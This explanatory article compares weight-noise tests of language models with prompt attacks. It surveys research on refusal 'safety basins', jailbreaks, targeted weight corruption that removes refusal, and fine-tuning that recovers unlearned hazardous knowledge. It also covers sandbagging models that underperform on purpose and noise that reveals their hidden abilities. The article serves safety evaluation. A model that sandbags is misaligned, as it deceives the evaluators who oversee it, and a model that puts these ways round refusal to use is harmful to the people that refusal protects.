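# Testing large language models by adding random noise to their weights, and how this differs from attacking their prompts

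## What weight noise is and what it tests

A weight-noise test measures how far a large language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can shift before the model behaves differently. The tester adds small random numbers to the weights, asks the original and altered models the same questions, and compares their answers. Researchers have used the method on models' refusal of harmful requests, on their mathematics and coding, and on models that deliberately do badly in tests. It requires access to the weights, so most published results come from open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models have between 0.5 billion and 120 billion weights.

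### The numbers inside a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical structure of connected nodes, that reads text and produces more text one piece at a time. Its weights, or parameters, represent the strength of the connections between nodes (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. After training they stay fixed, and the model uses the same weights for every input.

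The nodes are arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies the list by tables of weights (matrices), applies a few fixed functions and passes on a new list. These intermediate lists are called activations, or hidden states, and they change with the input. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes activation steering, which edits the hidden states directly while the model runs and leaves the parameters unchanged.

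Developers set a model's weights in stages. Pre-training aims to give the model general background knowledge by teaching it to predict large amounts of text, usually from the internet. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, selected dataset to make the model better at its intended tasks. Safety training is fine-tuning with a narrower purpose. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes that purpose as giving the model guardrails so that it can refuse harmful instructions.

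Safety training that changes a model's weights stores refusal in the same set of weights as grammar, arithmetic and chemistry. It adds no separate filter that a tester could leave out of the experiment. Adding noise to all the weights therefore disturbs everything the model has learned, and testers look for what fails first.

### Adding the noise

The operation is one addition:

θ′ = θ + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

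Here θ is the full list of weights, ε is a list of random numbers of the same length, and θ′ is the weights of the noised model. N(0, σ²I) means that each number in ε is drawn independently from the same bell curve, which is centred on zero and has standard deviation σ, the noise scale. About two thirds of the weights change by less than σ.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, write the same operation as θ′ = θ + σ·ε(s), where s is the seed of the random-number generator. With the original weights, the seed and the scale σ, anyone can rebuild a noised model without storing billions of random numbers for each draw.

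When a layer multiplies a hidden state z by a weight matrix W, adding noise E to W changes the result from Wz to (W + E)z = Wz + Ez. The perturbation Ez varies with the input because z does, but E stays the same for as long as the tester uses that noised model. Two inputs with similar hidden states therefore get similar perturbations. With Gaussian noise, the correlation between the two perturbations equals the cosine of the angle between the two hidden states.

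Gröger and colleagues measured something close to this by giving models random low-rank updates, a restricted kind of change to the weight matrices, and recording how each input's hidden states moved. Across 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, the movements had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with their average, where 1 would mean that every input moved in the same direction. Low-rank updates differ from independent noise on every weight, but the result fits the algebra, and a single draw of weight noise seems to act largely as a fixed bias on the model.

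Activation noise instead adds random numbers to the model's hidden states as it runs. If the tester draws new numbers each time, similar inputs are no longer shifted in the same way. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) uses activation noise to test whether a model can report that a sentence in its input has been disturbed. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) studies safety-trained models under weight noise, activation noise and quantisation (storing the numbers at lower precision), and treats them as three distinct perturbations, so a result for one should not be taken as a result for another.

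### A test from start to finish

1. Put a fixed set of questions to the unmodified model and record its score.
2. Copy the model, pick a small σ and a seed, and add the noise to the copy.
3. Put the same questions to the noised model, with the same wording and the same settings for generating text, and score the answers in the same way.
4. Go back to the original weights, raise σ and repeat, until the behaviour fails or the output stops being readable.
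5. Run the whole series again with new seeds.

Step 4 returns to the original weights because noise accumulates. Adding noise twice at scale σ is equivalent to adding it once at about 1.4σ, so a tester who skipped this step would misreport the noise level at which the behaviour broke.

Peng and colleagues tested refusal this way, except that they moved the model along one random direction at a time instead of drawing new noise at every level. They gave LLaMA2-7B-chat, a chat model with seven billion parameters, 80 harmful requests from a public collection called AdvBench. They sorted the answers into refusals and non-refusals with a keyword search, and used the share of non-refusals as the attack success rate. The model generated text deterministically, so a changed answer could only come from changed weights. They scaled each direction to the size of the weights in each layer and moved the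 model along it step by step, forwards and backwards. They tried eight directions and found that the average over three was already close to the average over all eight.

Three draws may be enough for an average of that sort, but they are too few for a search. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a small reproduction of an earlier result, prompted Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to underperform on school mathematics problems, then added increasing amounts of noise using several random seeds. The model's real ability came back with only some of the seeds. A tester who had tried just one of the other seeds would have concluded that noise has no effect.

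### Why test the neighbourhood of the trained weights

If each weight is a coordinate, a model with seven billion weights is one point in a space of seven billion dimensions. An ordinary evaluation tests the model only at that point, while adding noise to the weights moves it to nearby points. Testing the model at many of these points shows whether its refusal of harmful requests depends on the exact weight values training produced. It does if a slight change to the weights makes the model stop refusing.

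Testing with weight noise has practical value because released weights rarely stay the same. People quantise them to save memory and fine-tune them for new tasks.

Small changes to individual weights add up to a large distance when a model has billions of them. Gan and Isola used noise with σ = 0.001 when they counted how many nearby models outperform the original. This changes a typical weight by only about 0.001, but the combined change to a seven-billion-weight model has a length of about 84, which is σ times the square root of the number of weights. Almost every random draw has nearly this length, so draws differ almost entirely in direction.

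Any two random directions in weight space are nearly perpendicular, too. Peng and colleagues put the cosine between them at √(2/(πn)) for n weights, or roughly 0.00001 for seven billion weights. A random draw is also nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, including the one that later fine-tuning will take. A model can therefore pass many random draws even though a small change in an untested direction would make it harmful.

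### The word "architectural"

Some researchers call weight noise an architectural perturbation. *Smaller = Weaker?* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested code-writing models of 350 million to 33 billion parameters. It contrasted attacks on the prompt with "noise attacks on model architecture", meaning Gaussian or uniform noise added to the weights.

The label is misleading because noise doesn't change a model's architecture, meaning the number and width of its layers, how they connect, and which functions they apply. A noised model runs on the same code as the original. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) did change the architecture in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, where they removed the skip connections (links that let information bypass some layers) from a family of image classifiers and then trained the resulting networks. Fang and colleagues also use the word inconsistently.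 They write that quantisation works "without architectural modifications", but like noise, quantisation leaves the layers and connections unchanged and changes only how the model's numbers are stored. Their other term, model-level robustness, fits the experiment better.

### From fault tolerance to refusal

Researchers used weight noise to train neural networks before they used it to test them. In the early 1990s, in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, Murray and Edwards asked whether imprecise arithmetic during training, like that of analog chips, would do harm. They randomly changed each weight during training by up to 40 per cent of its size, and reduced the noise as the network converged. When the task was to find eyes in photographs of faces, the network classified 75.4 per cent of unseen images correctly at the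 highest noise level, compared with 67.9 per cent without noise. Networks trained with noise also held up better when Murray and Edwards deleted weights at random.

This may be because, in their algebra, averaging the training error over the noise adds a penalty that grows with the square of the output's sensitivity to each weight. Training therefore favours solutions that spread the computation across many weights. However, An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, found that weight noise improved results on new data for a classification problem but not for a regression problem, while input noise helped with both.

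In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. In their longer paper, *Flat Minima* (1997), they contrast it with a sharp minimum, where the weights must be highly precise for the network to work, and argue that flat minima go with simpler networks that overfit less. They treat Murray and Edwards's fault tolerance as a related condition. Researchers have disputed ever since whether flatness predicts performance on new data.

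Li and colleagues plotted a network's error along random Gaussian directions from its trained weights, scaling each direction to the weights it would disturb. They scaled the directions because noise of a fixed size can do very different damage to two networks that compute the same function. In many networks, for example, one can multiply a layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing any output, but this changes how much the same noise disturbs each layer.

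In 2024 Peng and colleagues used this plotting method with a simpler scaling, and plotted the attack success rate instead of the error. Four open models of seven or eight billion parameters kept refusing when their weights were near the trained values, but refusal dropped abruptly farther away, a pattern they named the safety basin. Measuring the stability of refusal this way is now one of the main uses of weight noise.

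Another use of weight noise is to expose ability that a model withholds. *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment*, by Tice, Kreer and colleagues, argues that deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, may add complexity to a model and so be less stable than the underlying ability. If so, noise should disrupt the sandbagging first. Their fuller paper, *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), reports that Gaussian noise can considerably raise the scores of models prompted or fine-tuned to sandbag.

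Researchers also use noise to compare the abilities of different models, or one model's abilities on different tasks. Fang and colleagues used it to compare quantised and full-precision versions of models. Gan and Isola scored 500 noised copies of Qwen2.5 models on seven tasks, including mathematics and chemistry. The copies that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others, and this tendency was stronger in larger models.

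Adding noise may also raise an honest model's score, which complicates the search for withheld ability. Gan and Isola argue that sandbagging does not explain the gains from their method, which picks the best noised copies of a model and combines their answers by vote. The method also improved the base version of OLMo3-7B, whose training data and recipe are public and contain no intentional sandbagging. Some of the improvement came from better formatting. When 50 selected copies of a three-billion-parameter model voted on school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points of the final accuracy came from problems that the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 came from problems that it had got wrong.

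Gröger and colleagues offer an explanation for such gains. In their experiments, a single learned vector per layer, the same for every input, matched the accuracy of a standard fine-tuning method. This suggests that the base model already has much of the ability and only needs to be shifted in the right direction. A random draw may sometimes provide that shift, which need not come from changing the weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) kept the model frozen, added a fixed random bias to its output scores, applied the same selection and voting, and still substantially improved results on specialised tasks.

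## How weight noise differs from prompt attacks

A prompt attack changes the text that a model reads and leaves its weights alone. The best-known prompt attacks are jailbreaks, inputs designed to get a harmful request past a model's refusal. If a model withstands weight noise but not a jailbreak, that doesn't show that prompts are a weaker point than weights, because the tests differ in how the change was chosen as well as in what was changed. An attacker kept the jailbreak because it worked, while the noise was random and generated without regard to its effect.

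### Two factors, four combinations

Where the change happens and how someone chooses it are separate factors. Together they give four combinations:

| | Random change to the prompt | Chosen change to the prompt | Random change to the weights | Chosen change to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Typos, stray spaces | An optimised jailbreak | Gaussian noise | Fine-tuning on harmful examples; the worst-case direction |
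| Access needed | Sending text | Sending text, often many times; some searches also use the weights | The weights | The weights, or a service that lets customers fine-tune |
| Likely cause in practice | Any user, by accident | A user who wants a forbidden answer | Hardware faults, which noise imitates only loosely | Someone who downloads the model, or an intruder |
| Reach | One conversation | One conversation, though others can copy the prompt | Every conversation with that copy of the model | Every conversation with that copy of the model |
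| What a failure shows | The behaviour depends on details of wording that should not matter | At least one input defeats the model as it stands | The behaviour depends on precise weights, at that noise scale | At least one change of that size removes the behaviour |
| What a pass leaves untested | Prompts that someone searched for; all changes to the weights | Prompts that the search missed; all changes to the weights | Directions that someone searched for; most prompts | Directions that the search missed; most prompts |

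To isolate the effect of changing the weights rather than the prompt, a tester has to choose both changes in the same way, comparing random typos with random weight noise, or a deliberate jailbreak with deliberate harmful fine-tuning. Even then, the two changes have no common unit of size, so no obvious number of typos matches noise of σ = 0.001. A tester can work around this by finding a number of typos and a noise scale that reduce the model's performance on harmless questions equally, then comparing refusal at those two settings.

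*Aligned but Fragile* similarly sorts threats to refusal into attacks on the input, deliberate changes to the model, and generic disturbances such as noise, quantisation and hardware faults. These categories leave out accidental changes to the prompt, which researchers have studied mainly as a problem for benchmarks.

### Random changes to the prompt

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured how much such accidents reduce models' performance. They altered the questions in eight standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding in ways that should leave the right answer unchanged. They added typos, split and merged words, put extra characters around the question, inserted irrelevant context and paraphrased. Human annotators and a language model checked samples of the altered questions and found that 99.8 per cent kept all the crucial information.

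The prompt alterations were grouped into families, and each figure here is a model's drop in score under the most damaging alteration in a family, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Word-level changes such as typos lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.5 percentage points, GPT-5 by 9.3 and the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B by 9.4. Padding the question with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than 2 points each, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 21.6. Paraphrasing did little harm to most models, though GPT-5 lost 5.7 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal internal reasoning and might have done better with more.

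Taking the worst alteration in each family is a mild form of choosing, so these figures overstate the harm from a typical accidental change. Character-level typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only about 2 per cent. A test can therefore fall between purely random and fully chosen changes. A tester who tries five random changes and reports the worst is slightly closer to carrying out an attack, as is one who tries 500 draws of weight noise and reports the worst.

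Damage also builds up when Qwen3-8B's prompts are altered in two ways, one after the other, with accuracy on MMLU falling by as much as about 45 per cent in tests by Romanou and colleagues. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step raised its accuracy but only slightly reduced its average drop under the most damaging word-level changes, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Across six open-weight models, a single kind of alteration changed the models' ranking in 63 per cent of cases.

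Their method of dividing up the variation would suit weight noise too. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly under a given wording, and 0 if it does not. Then:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance of the questions' average scores, so it is large when some questions are reliably easy and others reliably hard. V_prompt is the average variance within a question across its wordings. A question the model gets right under every wording adds nothing to V_prompt, while one it gets right under half of them adds the most. V_prompt made up about half of the total variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. To apply this to weight noise, a tester would replace the wordings with random draws of the noise.

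Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their V_prompt includes any variation that would have appeared without a change of wording. Models usually pick each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) isolates this variation in refusals by keeping the requests and weights fixed. It tests 876 harmful requests on four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each, for a total of 70,080 answers. Prompt tests and weight tests both need a baseline like this unless the model generates text deterministically, as it did in Peng and colleagues' tests.

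Random rewording can test refusal as well as knowledge. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) treats refusal in GPT-4-series models as a boundary in the space of prompts and looks for small changes to a prompt that cross it. It rewords each harmful request 25 times without using the model's answers to guide the next attempt. The rewordings come from five families of manipulation described in earlier jailbreak research, so they are more targeted than typos but less targeted than an optimised attack. The analysis accounts for the 25 versions of a request not being independent. Weight noise raises a similar issue, because 80 requests put to one noised model all share a single random draw of noise.

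The size of a change to the text is a poor predictor of its effect. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), two short openings that differed only in punctuation and whitespace gave harmful-response rates of 0.2 and 42.4 per cent on the same unsafe requests. The paper tested a base model, which has had pre-training but no safety training, so a chat model's responses may vary less.

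A model's activations can change even when its answers stay steady. *Latent Undertow* (2026) compared three small models' replies to clean prompts with their replies to copies containing typos. On harmless prompts, the intent of the reply stayed the same in 84 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the kind of typo. The same typos broke probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, which were used here to tell malicious prompts from benign ones. A developer who relies on such a monitor would have to test it separately from the replies.

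### Chosen prompts

Attackers find jailbreaks by searching for prompts that work. Some write prompts by hand, some have a second language model revise them, and some use the target model's gradients, which show how each small change to the input would alter the output. A single working prompt proves that the model can fail.

A failed search proves much less than a successful one. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) than particles in the known universe. Testers can't try them all, so the worst behaviour they find is only a lower limit on the worst behaviour that exists.

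### Random changes to the weights

Hardware is the main natural source of random changes to weights. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) lists radiation, voltage noise and ageing components as causes of flips in the bits (ones and zeros) that store each weight. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) represents memory faults as flipped bits in stored weights, and computation faults as flipped bits in activations. A fault in a stored weight affects every later answer until someone reloads the model, whereas a fault in a computation affects only the answer in progress. Error-correcting memory can repair single flipped bits, but some graphics processors and on-chip memories lack full protection.

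Gaussian noise imitates these faults poorly because it changes every weight slightly, while a flipped bit can change one weight a great deal and leave its neighbours untouched. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped random bits in the stored weights of OPT-125M, a very small language model, with 500 different seeds. Most of the resulting models predicted text about as well as before, but 26 (5.2 per cent) collapsed. In representative collapses, a single flipped bit was enough to cause the damage. If noise made a larger model fail at the same rate, a tester who used three draws would see no failures about 85 per cent of the time.

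Weight noise can have a modest effect on whether a model refuses plain harmful requests. *Aligned but Fragile* tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. At the highest of three noise levels, the attack success rate rose from 13.3 to 28.3 per cent when answers were checked for the opening phrases of a refusal, and from 10.7 to 16.7 per cent when they were scored by a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers. Over the same range, the noise also damaged the model's general command of language, raising its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 8.3 to 20.8.

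### Chosen changes to the weights

An attacker who chooses the direction of a weight change can do far more damage than random noise of the same size. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that models tolerated small steps in random directions, but in the worst-case direction the smallest step plotted removed every ability measured. An attacker can also target refusal alone. Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PrisonBreak*, showed that a very small, targeted corruption of a running model's stored weights can remove refusal for every user without changing any prompts.

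Che and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of where an attack is made, because they compared deliberate attacks on prompts with deliberate attacks on the model itself. They took versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been trained to "unlearn" hazardous biology, then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six forms of tampering with the models' weights or activations.

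The original model scored 70 per cent on multiple-choice questions about the unwanted subject. Representation rerouting, one of the best unlearning methods, cut that to 26 per cent, close to guessing. The strongest prompt attack raised the score only to 28 per cent, but the strongest tampering attack raised it to 66 per cent. An evaluator using only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Many such recoveries came from fine-tuning attacks that took at most 16 training steps on at most 128 examples. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks.

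This suggests that location matters when both changes are deliberate, at least for unlearned knowledge in this one family of models. The 11 attacks did not include random noise, so they provide no direct evidence about its effects.

### Why one test cannot replace the other

A model can pass a noise test and still fail a prompt attack. LLaMA2-7B-chat has a safety basin, meaning that it stays safe under small random changes to its weights, yet other researchers had already found jailbreaks that worked on it. A noise test checks whether the model still refuses ordinary harmful requests after its weights change. A jailbreak instead uses an unusual input, on which the model may never have refused reliably.

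There is less direct evidence for the opposite case, in which a model resists chosen prompts but stops refusing under slight random noise. This could plausibly happen if developers train a model against a list of known attacks and the refusals it learns depend on finely balanced weights. The unlearned models of Che and colleagues come close, since they resisted prompts but gave way when their weights were changed, though those changes were deliberate rather than random.

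Adding noise can also reveal differences between models that plain requests don't. Peng and colleagues gave four unmodified chat models all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, and the attack success rates ranged only from 0.19 to 2.5 per cent, with LLaMA2-7B-chat the lowest. Once they added noise, though, LLaMA3-8B-instruct kept refusing most reliably and Vicuna-7B least reliably. Someone choosing a model to fine-tune would want to know this, and it is hard to predict from the ordinary scores.

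### Jailbreak prompts on noised models

Peng and colleagues also combined weight noise with prompt attacks. They took jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and tried them on noised copies of LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B. Earlier researchers had produced these prompts by automated search against the original versions of the same two models. Some noised copies resisted prompts that worked on the original, and in both models the attack success rate was highly sensitive to small changes in the weights.

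The LLaMA2 result rests on six prompts, the only ones in JailbreakBench that had jailbroken the model. Four of them worked when Peng and colleagues tried them on the original weights, for an attack success rate of 66.67 per cent. Each prompt therefore moved the rate by almost 17 percentage points, and a noised copy with a rate of zero would have blocked four more prompts than the original.

The search had fitted the prompts to the original weights, not to a noised copy. Four of the six already worked, so noise could stop four from working but could make only two more work. The experiment shows that these prompts depend on the exact weights, but it doesn't show that the noised copies are safer. Testing that would require a new search against a noised copy, to see whether it took more effort or failed more often.

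Peng and colleagues also caution that adding noise to the weights before each answer would be a "naive defense", because attackers could look for prompts that work against the original model and several noised copies at once.

Random changes to the prompt can disable a jailbreak in much the same way. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied jailbreaks that append an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. Randomly replacing 10 per cent of the characters in that string brought the attack success rate below 1 per cent on Vicuna and Llama 2. The defence they built on this result makes several randomly altered copies of each incoming prompt, runs the model on all of them, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

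The defence's mathematical guarantee assumes that a jailbreak fails if at least a certain number of its characters change and works if fewer do. Real attacks may not have such a sharp threshold, so *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) gives a probabilistic guarantee for the same defence.

Other work suggests that not all jailbreaks are so delicate. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) optimised 10,000 attack strings per model and examined which ones also worked on other requests or other models. The strings that transferred pushed the model's activations strongly away from its refusal direction, a pattern of activation associated with declining a request. A lightly noised copy is much more similar to the original than a separately trained model is, so a string that transfers between models would probably also work on the noised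 copy, though this study did not test that.

### The case against a strict separation

A model's output depends on both its weights and its input. If a change to the weights and a change to the prompt produce the same activations at some layer, and the later layers are unchanged, the rest of the computation is identical. Chen and colleagues use this idea to mathematically link robustness to weight changes with robustness to prompt changes at the model's first layer. On this view, it would be surprising if the results of weight noise and prompt attacks were unrelated.

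The system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message, affects how well a model's refusals withstand weight noise. Peng and colleagues measured this with a score of roughly 100 minus the average attack success rate of the noised models. When they removed the default system prompt from Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1, the score fell from 74 to 21. A noise result therefore applies to a model together with its system prompt, and a report that omits either is incomplete.

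Small changes inside a model can also make up for noise in its input. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, studied typos and formatting changes in three open-weight models of seven or eight billion parameters. They found that the effects of many random changes do not always cancel out. Averaged over the changes, the model's internal output M can shift in a consistent direction:

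E[M(x + δx)] ≠ M(x)

Here x is the clean input, δx is a random change to it, and E is the average over such changes. Their simplest remedy subtracts a constant b from the output to offset the shift, giving M*(x) = M(x) − b. This improved accuracy on altered prompts in some tasks. In others it did not help, because the shift had not changed right answers to wrong ones in a way that a constant could undo. Experiments by Gröger and colleagues suggested that random changes to the weights can cause a similar consistent shift.

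The broadest evidence comes from Che and colleagues, who tested 11 attacks on 65 unlearned models. Three underlying components accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how well the attacks worked, so a model's weakness to one attack was a good indication of its weakness to others. The two attacks most like undirected damage, pruning (deleting less important weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text, behaved much like prompt attacks that don't use gradients. Adding tampering results to prompt results also improved predictions of how well the worst prompt attack would work. When the prediction used four attacks, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

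All 65 models descend from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the overlap may not extend to other models. When Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with jailbreaks on nine models, they found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation between tampering and prompt attacks, which they attributed to the small number of models. Even a correlation of 0.83 leaves room for a model to do well on one test and badly on the other, and safety testers most need to find such models. The evidence favours running both tests and treating a poor result on one as a reason to look harder at the other.

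### Which question calls for which test

- Will users' ordinary mistakes change the answers? Make random changes to the prompts, and repeat the unaltered prompts to see how much the answers vary anyway.
- Can someone with only a chat window get a forbidden answer? Search for jailbreaks against the exact model and system prompt that users will reach.
- Does refusal depend on the precise values of the weights? Add weight noise, with several draws at each scale.
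- Will refusal survive one particular quantised format or fine-tuning run? Make that change and test the result. Weight noise is a stand-in for when nobody yet knows what the change will be.
- Is it safe to publish the weights? Use deliberate weight changes, starting with harmful fine-tuning. Weight noise can give a cheap early warning, but a pass is no clearance.
- Would a jailbreak still work after a small update to the model? Run the known prompts on noised copies, then search for new prompts against those copies.

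## What tolerance of weight noise proves about changed prompts

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, give a mathematical argument that a model that keeps refusing harmful requests when its weights are noisy will also, up to a point, keep refusing when someone changes the wording. They convert a changed word into an equivalent change to the weights, then use the model's average score under noise to set an upper limit on the harm that a weight change of that size can do. The argument works under certain conditions, but it covers only very small changes, which in their own example include hardly any replacement of one word by another.

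The paper was retitled *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* in later drafts, and the machine-learning conference ICLR lists it for 2026 as *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. The ICLR abstract describes the size of a model's basin, the region of weight space where its performance hardly changes, as "guaranteeing" robustness to changed inputs, which is a stronger claim than the mathematics supports.

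### From a changed token to a changed weight

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. These numbers are also weights, and they form the columns of the embedding matrix W, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. If token i is written as a vector eᵢ with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, the product Weᵢ is column i.

Suppose a user replaces token i with token j. The next layer then receives Weⱼ instead of Weᵢ. Someone with access to the weights could have the same effect without touching the prompt, by overwriting column i with a copy of column j. The length of that weight change is the distance between the two embeddings:

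r = ‖Weᵢ − Weⱼ‖

If the user replaces several different tokens, r is the square root of the sum of the squared distances. More generally, a weight change δW and an input change δx have the same effect on the first layer when δW·x = Wδx, because then:

Wx + δW·x = W(x + δx)

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, had already compared the two kinds of change in a single linear layer, to give an intuition rather than a proof. The third version of Chen and colleagues' paper also calls the equivalence heuristic.

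The equivalence holds only when the user replaces every occurrence of token i, because overwriting column i changes how the model reads all of them. Even then, the results can differ if token i appears in the answer, since the model also reads its own answer as it writes. Many jailbreaks also add text to a request, which editing W cannot do because it only changes how the model reads the tokens already there.

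Some models, including the smaller Qwen2.5 ones, use the same matrix to read tokens and to choose which token to write next. Overwriting a token's column in that matrix also changes how likely the model is to write that token, which a change to the prompt doesn't do directly. Qwen2.5-7B, the model in the worked example, uses separate matrices for the two steps.

### How averaging over noise limits the damage

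The second step uses randomised smoothing, a technique best known from work on image classifiers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) showed how to turn any classifier that works well under Gaussian noise into one that provably withstands small changes to its input. Chen and colleagues add the noise to weights instead of images.

Let J be a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and let p be the average of J over noised copies of the model. Now change the original weights in any direction by a total length r, and make noised copies of the result. Their average score is at least:

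Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve falls below z. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1.282) = 0.9. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.282. The formula converts the average score into a number of standard deviations, subtracts the length of the weight change measured in units of σ, and converts the result back into a score.

Such a limit exists because the average is taken over a cloud of noised copies centred on the original weights. Changing the weights moves the centre of the cloud. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the two averages are taken over mostly the same models and can't differ much. A single model's score can drop from 1 to 0 over an arbitrarily short distance, but averaging over the cloud spreads that drop over a distance of roughly σ.

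In the worst case, the model scores 1 everywhere on one side of a flat boundary and 0 everywhere on the other, and the weight change points straight at the boundary. If 90 per cent of the noisy weight settings score 1, their centre is 1.282σ from the boundary. Moving the centre r closer leaves a share Φ(1.282 − r/σ) scoring 1, which is exactly the bound. Cohen and colleagues proved that their version of the guarantee is tight, so nobody can improve on it knowing only the average score and the noise scale.

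*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) states the same result as a maximum rate of change, with Φ⁻¹ of the averaged score changing by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Chen and colleagues also give a simpler, weaker limit on the averaged score itself, which falls by at most r/(σ√(2π)) over a distance r.

### The worked example

Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on the harmful requests in AdvBench with noise of σ = 0.003. They concluded, with 99 per cent confidence, that the noised copies scored at least 0.9 on average. Putting p = 0.9 into the formula gives these guaranteed minimum scores:

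| Length of weight change (r) | Minimum average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 |
| 0.002 | 0.73 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 |
| 0.004 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

The guarantee falls to 0.5 at a length of about 0.0038. The weaker, straight-line limit would reach 0.5 at about 0.003.

These are tiny distances. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion weights, so a typical draw of the same noise has a length of about 260, some 68,000 times 0.0038. A model can tolerate noise of length 260 and still have a guarantee that stops at 0.0038, because the noise is spread over billions of directions and its component along any one direction chosen beforehand is typically only about 0.003. The guarantee has to hold in the worst direction, and the noise is typically no larger in that direction than in any other, however many weights the model has.

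More sampling would not help much. If the model refused in all of 100,000 draws, the 99 per cent lower limit on p would be about 0.99995, and the guarantee would still fall to 0.5 at a length of 0.012.

Chen and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how far the guarantee extends. In an appendix to the first version, they list a "guaranteed region" of 0.1 for this model, more than 20 times the distance their theorem gives for a minimum score of 0.5. At 0.1, the theorem's minimum score is zero to over 200 decimal places. The third version lists 0.01, where the minimum is about 0.02. Anyone applying the result should calculate the distance from p, σ and the lowest acceptable score rather than take it from either list.

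Chen and colleagues propose to certify a prompt as safe if its average score stays above 0.5, where a safety detector gives higher scores to safer answers. If the detector gives only 0 or 1, an average of 0.5 means that half of the noised copies produce a harmful answer. A majority is enough for a classifier that takes a vote, but few developers would accept a model that refuses only half the time. If the average starts at 0.9 and must stay at 0.85 or more, the change can be no longer than about 0.0007.

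### Which substitutions the bound can certify

Chen and colleagues plotted the distances between Qwen2.5-7B's token embeddings on a scale from 0 to 1.6, and only a small fraction were short enough to certify. At a distance of 1, which is about 260 times 0.0038, the formula provides no guarantee.

They report that the substitutions they could certify were mainly of two kinds. Some swapped special or rarely used tokens, such as a start-of-text marker, a full stop, an ellipsis and certain blanks. Many others swapped a token for the same token with a space in front, since the model's vocabulary lists "hi" and " hi" separately. The first version gives no distances for individual pairs, so readers can't check which fall within 0.0038. That check matters more because the "guaranteed region" is inconsistent.

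None of this covers jailbreaks, or even ordinary typos, since a misspelling usually replaces one or more common tokens with quite different ones.

A substitution that can't be certified may still be harmless, because the formula gives only a minimum score and the actual score may be much higher. For example, the character-level typos that Romanou and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4.5 did little harm, though no guarantee of this kind would have covered them. The small number of certifiable substitutions therefore doesn't show that current models are generally sensitive to changed inputs, although Chen and colleagues draw that further conclusion.

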